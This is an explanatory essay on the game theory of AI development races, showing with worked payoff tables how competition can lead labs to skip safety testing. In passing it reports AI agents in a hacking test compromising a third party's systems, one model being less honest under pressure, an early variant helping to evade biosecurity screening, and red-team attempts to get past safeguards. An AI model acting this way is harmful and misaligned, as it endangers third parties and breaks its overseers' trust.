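# Why a developer racing for a large prize may skip safety testing: the expected-value reasoning

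## The choice facing a developer with no rival

A company that has nearly finished a powerful new technology can search it for dangerous faults before release and repair the ones it finds. The search takes staff, money and time, so a company that skips it spends less and finishes sooner but accepts a greater chance that something goes badly wrong. The choice matters a good deal in artificial intelligence, where several firms are building similar systems at once, each hopes to gain by being early, and a serious fault could injure people who had no say in the decision.

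Critics call this contest a race to the bottom, in which each firm reduces its safety work for fear of falling behind. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, posted an open letter asking all AI labs to stop training their most powerful systems for at least six months and to use the time to develop shared safety protocols. The letter had 33,707 signatures by late September 2024, according to *AI Safety and Competition* (2026), an economic analysis by Choi, Jeon and Menicucci of when firms release AI systems.

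A developer with no rival usually has more reason to test when the reward is large than when it is small, because a disaster would take the reward away. The size of the reward therefore does not explain by itself why developers in a race skip safety testing.

### What testing before release involves

Leading AI labs describe their testing in system cards, long documents that they publish when they release a new system. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one system that differ only in their safeguards, came out on 1 September and runs to more than 200 pages. The tests fall into seven areas:

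- catastrophic risks under the company's own safety policy, such as help with biological and chemical weapons
- skill at hacking
- answers to harmful requests
- safety when the system carries out tasks on a computer by itself
- alignment, meaning whether the system behaves as its developer intends
- the possible welfare of the system itself
- general ability

Anthropic does most of this work in-house, and much of it is automatic, but the slower part needs people. In one exercise, five biologists with doctorates worked with experts in the use of language models and had 16 hours to plan a defence of crops against an invented pathogen. Anthropic wanted to know whether the system could make up for expertise that a team lacked. To a large extent it could, since the graders could not reliably tell the plans of plant specialists from those of other microbiologists. Trajectory Labs, an outside contractor,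 spent about 74 hours and made more than 6,500 requests trying to get past the safeguards of Fable 5.1, and obtained no working attack from that system alone. METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, had access for ten business days to judge how far the system could automate AI research.

Anthropic may omit the most laborious studies for a system that does not advance the frontier, because it considers the results unlikely to change its assessment of the risk. These studies include trials that measure how much the system helps people with a dangerous task.

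OpenAI takes a similar approach. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes an alignment test that can block a system from use even inside the company. It also reports that, in a simulation on more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, Astra drew roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which covers the next major version, groups the tests of dangerous ability under biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement.

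Safety testing sometimes leads directly to a repair. SecureBio, an organisation that studies biological risks, received GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October 2026. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), an early variant without its outer layer of filters rarely refused requests for help in evading biosecurity screening. SecureBio told OpenAI, which supplied an updated variant that refused every such request. SecureBio delivered its final report on 13 November, and OpenAI released the system on 17 November. The repair strengthened one of several layers of protection, and every variant with the full set of safeguards had refused such requests all along.

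Safety work can delay a release. OpenAI reported in *Path to Astra*, a statement of 1 September 2026, that it had delayed parts of Astra's development and release over several weeks while it strengthened and tested protections. It had also paused some of its training for two weeks after the "Hugging Face incident", in which AI agents taking a hacking test compromised a third party's systems.

### The lone developer's calculation

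A developer, or lab, is the firm, research team or state that decides whether to test. The prize is what the developer gains from finishing first if no disaster follows, and a developer with no rival is sure to finish first. A disaster is the harmful outcome that testing makes less likely. It destroys the prize and may also harm other people. The developer can either test, which means finding and repairing faults before release, or skip testing. It compares the expected values of these two options. To calculate each one, it multiplies the value of each possible outcome by that outcome's probability and adds the results.

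Suppose a lab's new system has a 10% chance of containing a fault that causes a disaster. A test catches 80% of such faults and the lab repairs whatever the test catches, so testing lowers the risk to 2%. The prize is worth 100 and the test costs 3, both in the same unit, such as billions of dollars. These numbers are invented to keep the arithmetic easy.

- Skipping: 0.90 × 100 = 90
- Testing: 0.98 × 100 − 3 = 95

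The lab therefore tests, even though it gives no weight to the people a disaster would hurt, because its own prize is at stake. Testing costs 3 and raises the lab's chance of keeping the prize of 100 by 8 percentage points. That increase adds 8 to the lab's expected value, for a net gain of 5, and the lab would still test at any cost below 8.

The same reasoning works for any numbers. Let *p* be the risk of disaster without a test and *q* the risk with one. Let *V* be the prize and *c* the cost of the test. Let *h* be any harm that the developer itself would suffer in a disaster on top of losing the prize, such as damages it would have to pay. Skipping then has an expected value of (1 − *p*)*V* − *ph*, and testing has one of (1 − *q*)*V* − *qh* − *c*. Subtract the first from the second, and testing is the better choice when

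(*p* − *q*) × (*V* + *h*) > *c*.

The developer should test if the reduction in risk, multiplied by everything it stands to lose, exceeds the cost of the test. In the example, *h* is zero, so testing leaves the lab 0.08 × 100 − 3 = 5 ahead. If the lab also expected to pay 50 in damages after a disaster, *h* would be 50 and testing would leave it 0.08 × 150 − 3 = 9 ahead.

With *h* at zero, the margin in favour of testing is 0.08 times the prize, minus 3. It grows with the prize:

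| Prize | Value of skipping | Value of testing | Margin for testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 6.8 | −2.2 |
| 37.5 | 33.75 | 33.75 | 0 |
| 100 | 90 | 95 | 5 |
| 1,000 | 900 | 977 | 77 |

A lone developer therefore skips the test only when the prize is below 37.5, because the test then costs more than the expected loss it prevents. Above that point, the case for testing gets stronger as the prize grows.

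A larger prize also justifies more testing. Suppose the lab could buy a second test, again for 3, that caught 80% of the faults the first one missed. The risk would fall from 2% to 0.4%. With a prize of 100, the second test is worth only 1.6, less than its price, so the lab stops after one. With a prize of 1,000, it is worth 16, so the lab pays for both. Anthropic's practice of dropping laborious studies that would probably change nothing follows the same logic, since a test that doesn't reduce the risk isn't worth its cost.

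A developer with no rival still won't reliably protect other people. A lab with a prize of 20 skips the test because testing would save it only 1.6 on average, even if a disaster would do 1,000 worth of harm to others. It protects the public only as a by-product of protecting its prize, so a small prize gives it little reason to test. But people usually worry about developers pursuing enormous prizes, and for them the calculation so far strongly favours testing. If such a developer skips the test, the reason must be something other than the size of the prize.

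### When a larger prize favours early release

Choi and colleagues also begin with a lone developer, but in their model a larger prize has the opposite effect. The firm can release its product in the first of two periods or spend that period on beta testing, meaning private trials before any sale. A safe product earns a profit in each period it is on the market. An unsafe one causes a disaster, and the firm must pay a liability that may be less than the harm to society. The firm can withdraw an unsafe product after the first period to prevent further harm.

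The result depends on two features of this set-up. First, testing costs the firm a whole period's profit, so a test costs more when the prize is larger. Second, a test can reveal that a product is unsafe but can't make it safe. A bad test result therefore benefits the firm only by letting it avoid the liability, because a product that stays unsafe would never have earned anything.

Suppose the risk is 10% and the detection rate is 80%, as in the earlier example, and both periods count equally. Under Choi and colleagues' formulas, waiting then costs the firm 0.9 of a period's profit on average and saves it 0.08 of the liability. The firm therefore waits only if the liability is more than 11.25 times a period's profit. If the profit doubles, so does the liability needed to make the firm wait. The risk falls by the same 0.08 as in the earlier example, but this now protects the firm only from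 a penalty, since there is no longer a prize to protect as well.

A larger prize therefore leads a lab to take more care only if the lab can repair the faults it finds and the cost of testing does not rise with the prize. AI labs have a mixed record on repair. Within days, OpenAI fixed the weakness that SecureBio reported. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was less honest under pressure than its recent predecessors, disclosed the tendency, and released the system. This was far from a disaster, but it shows that a lab can find a fault without removing it.

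The cost of delay is easier to judge, at least for a lab with no rival. In the example, a delay would have to destroy about 8% of the prize to make skipping the tests the better choice for a prize of any size. A lone developer that waited three weeks, roughly the time between SecureBio's first access and the public release, would lose much less, because it would still collect the prize later. At an interest rate of 10% a year, that wait reduces the prize's value by about 0.6%. For faults that the lab knows how to repair, a fixed cost of testing is therefore a fair approximation, and the lone developer still has reason to be cautious.

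### What the calculation takes for granted

The lab in the example knows that its risk is 10% and that a test will reduce it to 2%. Real labs have to rely on rougher judgements. Anthropic rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its systems as "low". It used to say "very low", and it attributes the change to greater uncertainty after recent incidents. Neither phrase can be put into the formula. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review of the system card for Anthropic's next version, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) called the company's decisions about risk categories "a function of vibes", meaning that Anthropic gathers a great deal of data and then decides by feel whether the new system has crossed a line. Mowshowitz thought most of these decisions were good, but disputed one about the automation of research.

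The example also assumes that the test is effective. With a prize of 100, a test that caught fewer than 30% of the dangerous faults would cut the risk by less than three percentage points and would not be worth its cost of 3. The example assumes too that the lab is risk-neutral, so it values a 90% chance of 100 at exactly 90. A developer that liked or disliked gambles would value the same odds differently.

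The lab can treat three weeks of testing as a small loss mainly because we assume it has no rival. If another developer were three weeks behind, the lab could lose the whole prize through the same delay.

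## How winner-take-all competition makes skipping pay

Suppose a second lab is working on the same technology and the race is winner-take-all, meaning the first to finish gets the whole prize and the other gets nothing. The lone developer's numbers still apply: a prize of 100, a 10% risk of disaster without testing or 2% with it, and a test that costs 3. If both labs make the same choice, each has an even chance of finishing first. If only one tests, the lab that skips the test has a head start and wins 80% of the time. A lab that tests pays for the test whether or not it wins. Only the winner releases its system, so only the winner can cause a disaster. For now the calculation leaves out any harm beyond the lost prize.

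### The two-lab example

Each lab's expected value is its chance of winning, times its chance of avoiding a disaster, times the prize, minus the cost of any test:

- Both test: 0.50 × 0.98 × 100 − 3 = 46 for each lab
- One lab skips and its rival tests: 0.80 × 0.90 × 100 = 72 for the skipper
- One lab tests and its rival skips: 0.20 × 0.98 × 100 − 3 = 16.6 for the tester
- Both skip: 0.50 × 0.90 × 100 = 45 for each lab

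The table shows what a lab receives for each choice of its own and of its rival.

| | Rival tests | Rival skips |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab tests** | 46 | 16.6 |
| **Lab skips** | 72 | 45 |

A developer's best reply is the choice with the highest expected value, given what its rival does. If the rival tests, the best reply is to skip, because skipping has an expected value of 72 and testing has 46. If the rival skips, skipping is still the best reply, with 45 against 16.6 for testing. A developer therefore doesn't need to guess what its rival will do.

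A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices from which no developer gains by changing only its own choice. The only one here is for both labs to skip testing. If both were testing, either could move from 46 to 72 by skipping. The game is a prisoner's dilemma because each lab does better by skipping whatever the other does, yet both prefer the outcome in which both test, which is worth 46 to each instead of 45.

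The labs lose only 1 each by ending up in the wrong place, but the risk of disaster rises from 2% to 10%.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) attributes this structure to people who favour racing to build artificial general intelligence, and disputes it. It argues, among other things, that racing makes the opponent more likely to race too. The table treats the rival's choice as fixed. If a lab's skipping caused a rival to skip that would otherwise have tested, skipping would be worth 45 to the lab and testing 46, so it would test.

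### Why the prize now works against testing

When the rival tests, a lab raises its expected payoff by 26 if it skips testing. Skipping raises its chance of winning by 30 percentage points, and a win with a tested system is worth 98, so the head start adds 29.4. The lab also saves the 3 that the test would have cost. But it wins 80% of the time with a system that is 8 percentage points more likely to cause a disaster, which lowers its expected payoff by 6.4. The lone developer faced the same trade-off between risk and the cost of testing, but had no rival to gain a head start over.

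If a developer's rival tests, skipping is worth 0.72*V* to the developer and testing is worth 0.49*V* − 3, where *V* is the size of the prize. Skipping is therefore worth 0.23*V* + 3 more than testing, and this gain grows with the prize.

| Prize | Lone developer's gain from testing | Gain from skipping against a rival that tests |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | −2.2 | 5.3 |
| 100 | 5 | 26 |
| 1,000 | 77 | 233 |

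The winner-take-all rule causes this reversal. If the two labs were sure to split the market equally, whichever finished first, and a disaster cost only the lab that caused it, each would face the same choice as a lone developer with a prize of 50. Testing would be worth 46 and skipping 45, whatever the rival did, so both labs would test. These values match the ones in the table for when both labs test or both skip, so winner-take-all changes the payoffs only when one lab tests and the other skips.

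Even a small head start can make skipping the better choice. If a lab that skips testing has a chance *w* of beating a tester, its expected value is 90*w*, against 46 for testing. Skipping therefore has the higher expected value once *w* passes 46/90, or just over 51%, which is little more than one percentage point above an even race. The conclusion hardly depends on the invented figure of 80%.

But a larger prize can also make skipping less attractive. As the prize grows, the 3 spent on the test matters less, and the chance of winning needed to make skipping worthwhile rises towards 0.49/0.90, or about 54%. If skipping raised a lab's chance only to 52%, the lab would skip for a prize of 100 but test for a prize of 1,000, much like a developer with no rival. A larger prize favours skipping only when skipping raises the lab's chance of winning by more than about four percentage points.

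A small prize can also remove the dilemma without making anyone safer. The labs prefer testing together to skipping together only if 0.49*V* − 3 is more than 0.45*V*, which requires a prize above 75. With a smaller prize, both labs would agree to skip.

### From patent races to AI races

Economists modelled winner-take-all races for patents long before anyone applied such models to AI. Loury (1979), in *Market Structure and Innovation*, modelled identical firms that each spend a sum on research and then wait for a discovery whose date depends partly on luck. The first firm to make the discovery takes the prize. Each firm spends more than would be best for the firms as a group, because it ignores how its spending lowers the others' chances of winning.

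The economists Dasgupta and Stiglitz argued in *Uncertainty, Industrial Structure, and the Speed of R&D* (1980) that competition might make research too fast but too cautious. De Meza and Klette replied in *Is the market biased against risky R&D?* (1986) that under winner-take-all competition, firms may choose research strategies that are riskier than is best for society, and never choose safer ones when invention times are symmetrically distributed. The risk they disagreed about was uncertainty over when an invention would arrive, which did not endanger anyone outside the race.

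Others asked how the gap between firms affects their behaviour. Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues found in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* that even a tiny head start can sometimes drive rivals out of a race. Vickers found in *Patent Races and Market Structure* (1985) that firms compete hardest when they are nearly level and ease off once one takes the lead. Models of AI races add the possibility of a disaster, which is more likely when the winner has cut corners. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), one such model, calls the resulting underinvestment in safety a familiar mechanism and tries to measure its size.

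### A race decided by capability minus safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in *AI & Society* in 2016) lets each team choose how careful to be, while the two-lab example allows only testing or skipping.

Each team has a capability that is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and a maximum µ. It chooses a safety level from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its project succeeds rather than causing a disaster, so a winner with a safety level of 0.7 has a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

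A team receives 1 if its own project succeeds, 1 − *e* if a rival's succeeds, and 0 if anyone causes a disaster, where *e* is the team's enmity towards the rival. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster. The labs in the two-lab example have an enmity of 1, since the loser gets nothing whether its rival succeeds or there is a disaster.

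The maximum capability, µ, measures how much capability counts compared with cutting corners. In a race between two teams with an enmity of 1 and a µ of 1.5, the strongest possible team leads the weakest by 1.5, while a team that drops all its precautions adds 1 to its score. How much safety the teams choose depends on what they know about capabilities.

Suppose that no team knows any capability, even its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this close to the position of AI researchers when they wrote, who knew what resources they had but not how hard AI was to build. With nothing to tell them apart, both teams choose the same safety level and each wins half the time. Now let one team lower its safety by a small amount, say 0.01:

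- Its chance of winning rises by 0.01/µ. Each extra win replaces a rival's success with its own, which is worth the safety level times *e*.
- It runs an extra 0.01 risk of disaster in the half of races that it would have won anyway.

The team stops cutting safety when the gain from cutting further equals the loss, which happens when safety × *e*/µ = 1/2. The equilibrium safety level is therefore µ/(2*e*) for two teams and µ/(*en*) for *n* teams, up to a maximum of 1. In the example, the safety level is 0.75, which leaves a 25% risk of disaster.

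If each team knows its own capability *x* but not its rival's, the equilibrium safety level becomes *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), again up to 1. With two teams and an enmity of 1, each team gives up half its capability for safety. Neither gains by departing from this rule. If a team again cuts its safety by 0.01, it overtakes rivals up to 0.02 more capable than itself, because they too give up half their capability. Its chance of winning rises by 0.02/µ, and each extra win is worth its safety level, *x*/2, so it gains 0.01 × *x*/µ. But it already had an *x*/µ chance of winning, and the cut adds 0.01 to the risk of disaster if it wins, so it loses the same amount. The more capable team always wins, and the higher of two random capabilities between 0 and 1.5 averages 1. The winner's safety level therefore averages 0.5, and the risk of disaster is 50%.

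If everyone's capability is public, the choice depends on the stronger team's lead. The weaker team can overtake it only by setting its own safety lower than the leader's by more than that lead. At an enmity of 1, the weaker team gets nothing from losing, so it will accept almost any risk to win. The highest safety level the leader can choose without being overtaken is therefore equal to its lead, because even a rival that takes no precautions can then only tie. For other degrees of enmity, the leader's safety is its lead divided by the enmity, *e*, up to a maximum of 1. In the example, the risk at an enmity of 1 is about 52%. This is slightly more than the 50% that the average lead of 0.5 would give, because the lead is greater than 1 in one race out of nine and safety can't exceed 1.

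### Why knowledge can raise the risk, and what more teams do

The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give the following risks of disaster for different races.

| Race | No capabilities known | Own capability known | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1, µ = 1.5 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5, µ = 1.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1, µ = 1.5 | 70% | 75% | 75% |
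| Two teams, *e* = 1, µ = 10 | 0% | 1.3% | 9.7% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1, µ = 10 | 0% | 0.5% | 22% |

In every row, teams are safest when they know nothing about capabilities. A team then can't tell whether cutting safety would decide the race, and its rivals' scores could lie anywhere across a wide range. Once teams know their own strength, the capable ones give up part of their advantage to be safer, and the scores bunch together. In the first row, the range of scores shrinks from 1.5 to 0.75, so the same cut in safety lets a team overtake twice as many possible rivals. Even the strongest possible team then chooses a safety level of only 0.75, the same level every team would have chosen if it knew nothing about capabilities.

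Under public knowledge, the danger is concentrated in close races. In the first row, the lead is below 0.5 more than half the time, and when it is, the winner's risk is over 50%.

Private and public knowledge differ most when ability matters a lot. With a µ of 10 and private knowledge, the winner can be dangerous only if both teams have capabilities below 2, which happens in 4% of races. With public knowledge, the winner is dangerous whenever the teams' capabilities are within 1 of each other, which happens in 19%. When enmity and µ are both low, the order can reverse, as in the second row, where public knowledge is slightly safer.

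More teams make the race more dangerous when capabilities are unknown or public, unless the teams are already completely safe. When each team knows only its own capability, more teams can reduce the danger. With a µ of 10, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 1.3% to 0.5%, because the best of five teams is rarely a weak one. Armstrong and colleagues still thought it generally more useful to encourage teams to merge, and to reduce enmity through joint projects and shared aims.

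The comparison between public and private knowledge depends heavily on this model's assumption that the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, added luck, so that a team with a lower score may still come first. They call a race decisive if a small lead in performance greatly raises the chance of winning. In their model, public knowledge is riskier than private knowledge only in highly decisive races. In less decisive races, rivals who know they are close have less to gain from skimping on safety, and rivals who discover a wide gap compete less. Ignorance remains at least as safe as private knowledge. As luck comes to dominate the outcome, teams stop taking risks altogether, just as both labs in the two-lab example would test if skipping hardly changed their odds of winning.

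Emery-Xu and colleagues see this pattern in the development of the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the path to a bomb was much clearer. The United States sharply raised its spending and later went ahead with the first test, although the physicist Edward Teller had worried that a bomb might ignite the atmosphere. The case fits the theory, but the United States had meanwhile entered the war, which would have been reason enough to hurry.

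Secrecy is still not a safe policy. Armstrong and colleagues warned that it can hinder the trust that agreements need. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* also describes a 2026 model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms choose how fast to advance. In that model, hidden capabilities make a slower pace harder to sustain.

### A race over many rounds

The teams in these models choose their level of safety once. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, modelled a race between two developers over many rounds, in which each developer can choose in each round whether to test. A developer that tests pays a small cost that round and moves at speed 1, while one that skips testing pays nothing and moves at a speed *s* greater than 1. Both earn small amounts along the way, and the first to finish wins a large prize, which they share if they finish together. A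 developer that always skips testing has a probability *p* of a disaster that wipes out everything it has earned. In the basic model, the disaster hurts only the developer that took the risk, and a developer that always tests never has one.

When the final prize is large enough, the small costs and earnings hardly matter. Suppose that the prize is worth 100 for each round of the race at normal speed. Han and colleagues average a developer's winnings over the rounds it needed, so a faster developer earns the prize at a higher rate. The payoffs per round are then approximately:

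| | Rival tests | Rival skips |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer tests** | 50 | 0 |
| **Developer skips** | (1 − *p*) × *s* × 100 | (1 − *p*) × *s* × 50 |

Two developers that both test do better than two that both skip if 50 is more than (1 − *p*) × *s* × 50. Dividing both sides by 50 and rearranging gives

*p* > 1 − 1/*s*.

If skipping makes a developer 1.5 times as fast, both are better off testing whenever the risk is above 33%.

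This doesn't mean that they will test. Han and colleagues imagine a population of developers that tend to imitate whoever is doing better and occasionally try something else. Which habit spreads depends on risk dominance. One choice is risk-dominant over another if it pays more on average against a rival that is equally likely to make either choice. Against such a rival, testing pays (50 + 0)/2 = 25. Skipping pays (1 − *p*) × *s* × (100 + 50)/2, or 75 × (1 − *p*) × *s*. Testing is therefore risk-dominant only if 25 is the larger number, which requires

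*p* > 1 − 1/(3*s*).

At a speed of 1.5, this threshold is 78%. The next table shows how the payoffs change as the risk rises. At every level of risk, testing has a payoff of 50 against a rival that tests and 25 against a rival that is equally likely to test or skip testing.

| Risk of disaster | Skipping against a tester | Both skip | Skipping against a rival equally likely to test or skip |
|---|---|---|---|
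| 20% | 120 | 60 | 90 |
| 60% | 60 | 30 | 45 |
| 70% | 45 | 22.5 | 33.75 |
| 90% | 15 | 7.5 | 11.25 |

When the risk is 20%, both developers would rather both skip testing than both test. At 60%, they are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each still does better by skipping if the other tests, but if both skip, each gets 30 instead of the 50 they would get if both tested.

At a risk of 70%, a developer facing a tester now does better to test, earning 50 rather than 45. But a developer facing a skipper still does better to skip, because testing would leave it with nothing. Game theorists call this structure a stag hunt, and each developer's choice now depends on how confident it is that the other will test. A developer with no idea what its rival will do skips, because skipping earns 33.75 on average and testing earns 25. Under that uncertainty, testing becomes the better bet only when the risk passes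 78%. In the paper's simulations, skipping took over the population at a risk of 60%, and testing did so at 90%.

Even then, skipping by all developers is still an equilibrium, because a developer that tests alone loses the prize. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses different payoffs in its laboratory version of the race. In that version, testing by all and skipping by all are each equilibria when the risk is between about 52% and 92%.

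More competitors widen the range of risks at which developers would be better off testing but skip it anyway. The range is 33% to 78% with two developers and 33% to 94% with five, because a larger group is more likely to include at least one developer that skips testing, and that developer wins. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) found much less skipping when some developers competed with many others and most competed with only a few. The results barely changed when every developer had the same number of rivals.

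The 33% figure arises because Han and colleagues reward speed for its own sake, so two developers that both skip collect the prize 1.5 times as fast. If the developers cared only about their total winnings, both would be better off testing at any risk above zero (ignoring the small cost of testing), and testing would be risk-dominant above 67% at any speed. The figure also counts only the developers' own winnings, not harm to anyone else. Making the tester share the loss from a skipper's disaster changes neither threshold, because a tester racing a skipper has almost nothing left to lose.

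Han and colleagues also considered a developer that tests in the first round and then copies its rival's previous move. When the final prize dominates, this threat of retaliation doesn't change the thresholds, because the copier is already behind by the time it responds. The rival that skipped testing keeps its lead to the end and wins the whole prize.

The threat works much better in a very long race, where the earnings along the way outweigh the distant prize. Losing one round then barely reduces the copier's total earnings. With the paper's earnings and costs, and no chance of anyone detecting the skipper, copying is risk-dominant over skipping once the risk of disaster passes 25%. For testing no matter what the rival does, the threshold is about 64%.

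## Who pays for safety and who benefits

In the two-lab example, if only one lab tests, the lab that skips its test gains 26 and the other loses 29.4, compared with both testing. Together they are 3.4 worse off, so the lab that skips gains only by taking part of the prize from its rival.

The example excludes harm to anyone outside the race. A lab may also skip tests because much of the damage from a disaster would fall on other people. This can happen without a race, and a race can lead a lab to skip tests even if the lab would bear all the damage itself.

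### Harm to others and prizes taken from rivals

An externality is an effect of a choice on other people that the chooser does not take into account. The standard example, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* also uses, is a factory whose pollution reaches people who never buy its products.

Externalities arise even without a race. The lone lab with a prize of 20 skipped a test that cost 3, although a disaster would have done 1,000 worth of harm to other people and the test would have reduced their expected harm by 80.

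*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) models a single developer that can release a system to everyone at once or test it on a limited group first. Customers pay less for a system that they expect to harm them, so the developer has some reason to avoid that harm. It has no such reason to protect people harmed by someone else's use of the system, for example through fraud. Its choices about testing and release therefore differ from what would be best for society. The developer in this model is also more optimistic about the risks than everyone else, which would distort its choices even if it bore all the harm. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) found a similar problem in a model where firms adopt a risky technology inefficiently if they don't count all the damage to society.

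According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, companies have less incentive to invest in safety when harm is spread thinly, comes late or is hard to trace to its source. If someone uses an AI system to make sexual images of a person without consent, the victim suffers harm that never appears in the developer's accounts. Liability can make the developer pay for some of that harm, but only if someone can trace it.

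Economists call it business stealing when a firm gains at a rival's expense. The rival's loss is also an externality under the definition above, but unlike the damage from pollution, it is matched by someone else's gain. Business stealing can happen without any danger to the public. For example, two firms racing to patent a better bicycle lock can both overspend on speed.

Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen (2007), in *Identifying technology spillovers and product market rivalry*, looked for business stealing in data on US firms from 1980 to 2001. To separate the benefit that a firm's research brings to others from the harm it does to competitors, they measured how close firms were in technology and, separately, how close they were in the products they sold. They found both effects, and the benefit from shared knowledge was larger. So business stealing occurs in ordinary industries, but that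 doesn't show that firms do too much research overall.

Competition can also reward safety, because a firm can win customers by being safer than its rivals. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one company that supplies a language model and several that compete to sell products built on it. In this model, competition generally leads the product companies to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profit. The supplier may invest too little, because it isn't fully paid for the benefits of its safety work.

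### Free riding among labs

A public good is something that one person can use without leaving less for others, and that nobody can be prevented from using. Protection from a disaster that would hurt every lab is a public good for the labs, no matter which of them pays for it.

Suppose three labs serve separate markets, so none can take business from another. Each business is worth 20, and a disaster at any lab would destroy all three, perhaps because governments would ban the technology. With the same risks as before (10% untested, 2% tested) and the same test cost of 3, each lab's expected value is:

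| | Neither of the others tests | One of the others tests | Both of the others test |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Lab tests** | 12.9 | 14.3 | 15.8 |
| **Lab skips** | 14.6 | 15.9 | 17.3 |

Each of the three labs does better by skipping testing, whatever the others do. But each would get 15.8 if all three tested and only 14.6 if all three skipped. This is a prisoner's dilemma, even though the labs aren't racing. A test is worth at most about 1.5 to the lab that runs it, but up to about 4.6 to the three labs combined.

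This is called free riding, because each lab prefers to leave the cost of protection to the others. It happens only when a test is worth its cost to the group but not to a single lab. In this example, that is true when each business is worth between about 14 and 39. If each business were worth 100, every lab would test for its own benefit, and the others would benefit from its test without paying for it.

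The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* adds the condition that one member's choice has little effect on what the others do. David Hume observed in the eighteenth century that two neighbours can easily agree to drain a shared meadow, but a thousand people cannot. There are only a handful of leading AI labs, so, like Hume's two neighbours, they may be able to notice and respond to each other's restraint. The public also benefits from their testing, but it is too large to reach an agreement so easily.

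### Gan's model of speed and shared danger

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Li Gan combined free riding and business stealing in one model and estimated how much each contributes. Labs in the model choose how fast to develop AI, not whether to test it. Slower development can be safer because safety research continues in the meantime.

The model covers a takeoff period, which starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. It has four main parts:

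- **Compute.** Each lab has a stock of computing power that doubles every six months. It puts 5% into safety research, chooses a fixed share for research on capability, and uses the rest to serve customers. With 50% in capability research, the takeoff lasts 18 months.
- **Safety knowledge.** This builds up over time and reduces the danger at every later stage. A year of safety research at the normal rate removes almost two-thirds of the danger that would otherwise remain.
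- **Hazard.** This is the monthly rate at which a disaster occurs, if none has happened yet. Some of it comes from having a powerful system in use, and some from training a stronger one whose properties nobody yet knows. A disaster at any lab destroys what every lab has at stake.
- **Prize.** Each lab keeps a business of its own if no disaster occurs, and one of them also wins a prize for commercial leadership. The earlier a lab finishes compared with its rivals, the better its odds of winning the prize.

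A lab that slows down reaches each level of capability with more safety knowledge, but it also spends more months exposed to the danger at that level. In Gan's main calculation, the extra knowledge outweighs the longer exposure, so delay reduces the risk.

Finishing first matters less in this contest than in the winner-take-all race of the two-lab example. A lab that finishes a year before two tied rivals has a 55% chance of winning the prize, compared with about 33% if all three finish together.

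### When a lab accepts another month of delay

Gan calls the reduction in danger from one more month of delay the value of a month. If it is 1%, a month's delay by all the labs raises their chance of avoiding a disaster by about 1% of its current level. A lab compares this benefit with what the delay costs it. Four quantities determine the cost:

- *N* is the number of labs, here three.
- *r* is the discount rate, the loss from receiving money a month later, here 0.25%.
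- κ (kappa) measures how much an early finish improves a lab's odds of winning the prize, here 0.075 per month. A one-month head start multiplies its odds against a rival by about 1.08, and a one-year head start by about 2.5.
- π is the prize's share of everything the labs have at stake, here 0.5.

Under a common rule, all the labs delay together, so none falls behind another. Each month of delay costs a lab *r*, or 0.25%, because it receives its money a month later. The labs therefore accept another month of delay if its value is at least *r*.

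Now suppose each lab decides for itself, but the prize goes to a lab chosen by lottery. A lab that delays alone still loses *r*. Because it accounts for one *N*th of the total danger, its delay reduces that danger by only one *N*th of the value of a month. The other labs get the same reduction without delaying. The lab therefore delays only if the value of a month is at least *Nr*, or 0.75%.

In a race, a lab that delays alone also gives up some of its chance at the prize. Suppose three labs each have a business worth 1 and compete for a prize worth 3, so the prize is half of the total value of 6. Each lab expects 1 from its business and 3 × 1/3 = 1 from the prize, for a total of 2. If one lab delays by a month, its chance of winning falls from 33.3% to about 31.7%, which lowers its expected total by 0.05, or 2.5%. In general, the loss as a fraction of what the lab expected is κ(*N* − 1)π/*N*.

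The racing lab therefore accepts another month of delay only if

value of a month ÷ *N* ≥ *r* + κ(*N* − 1)π/*N*.

Multiplying both sides by *N* gives a minimum value of *Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π. With Gan's numbers, this is 3 × (0.25% + 2.5%), or about 8.3%. Labs slow down until the value of another month falls to the minimum they require, which leads to these results:

| | Minimum value of another month | Compute used for capability research | Takeoff period | Risk of disaster |
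|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common rule | *r* = 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Separate choices, no contest | *Nr* = 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Race | *Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π = 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |

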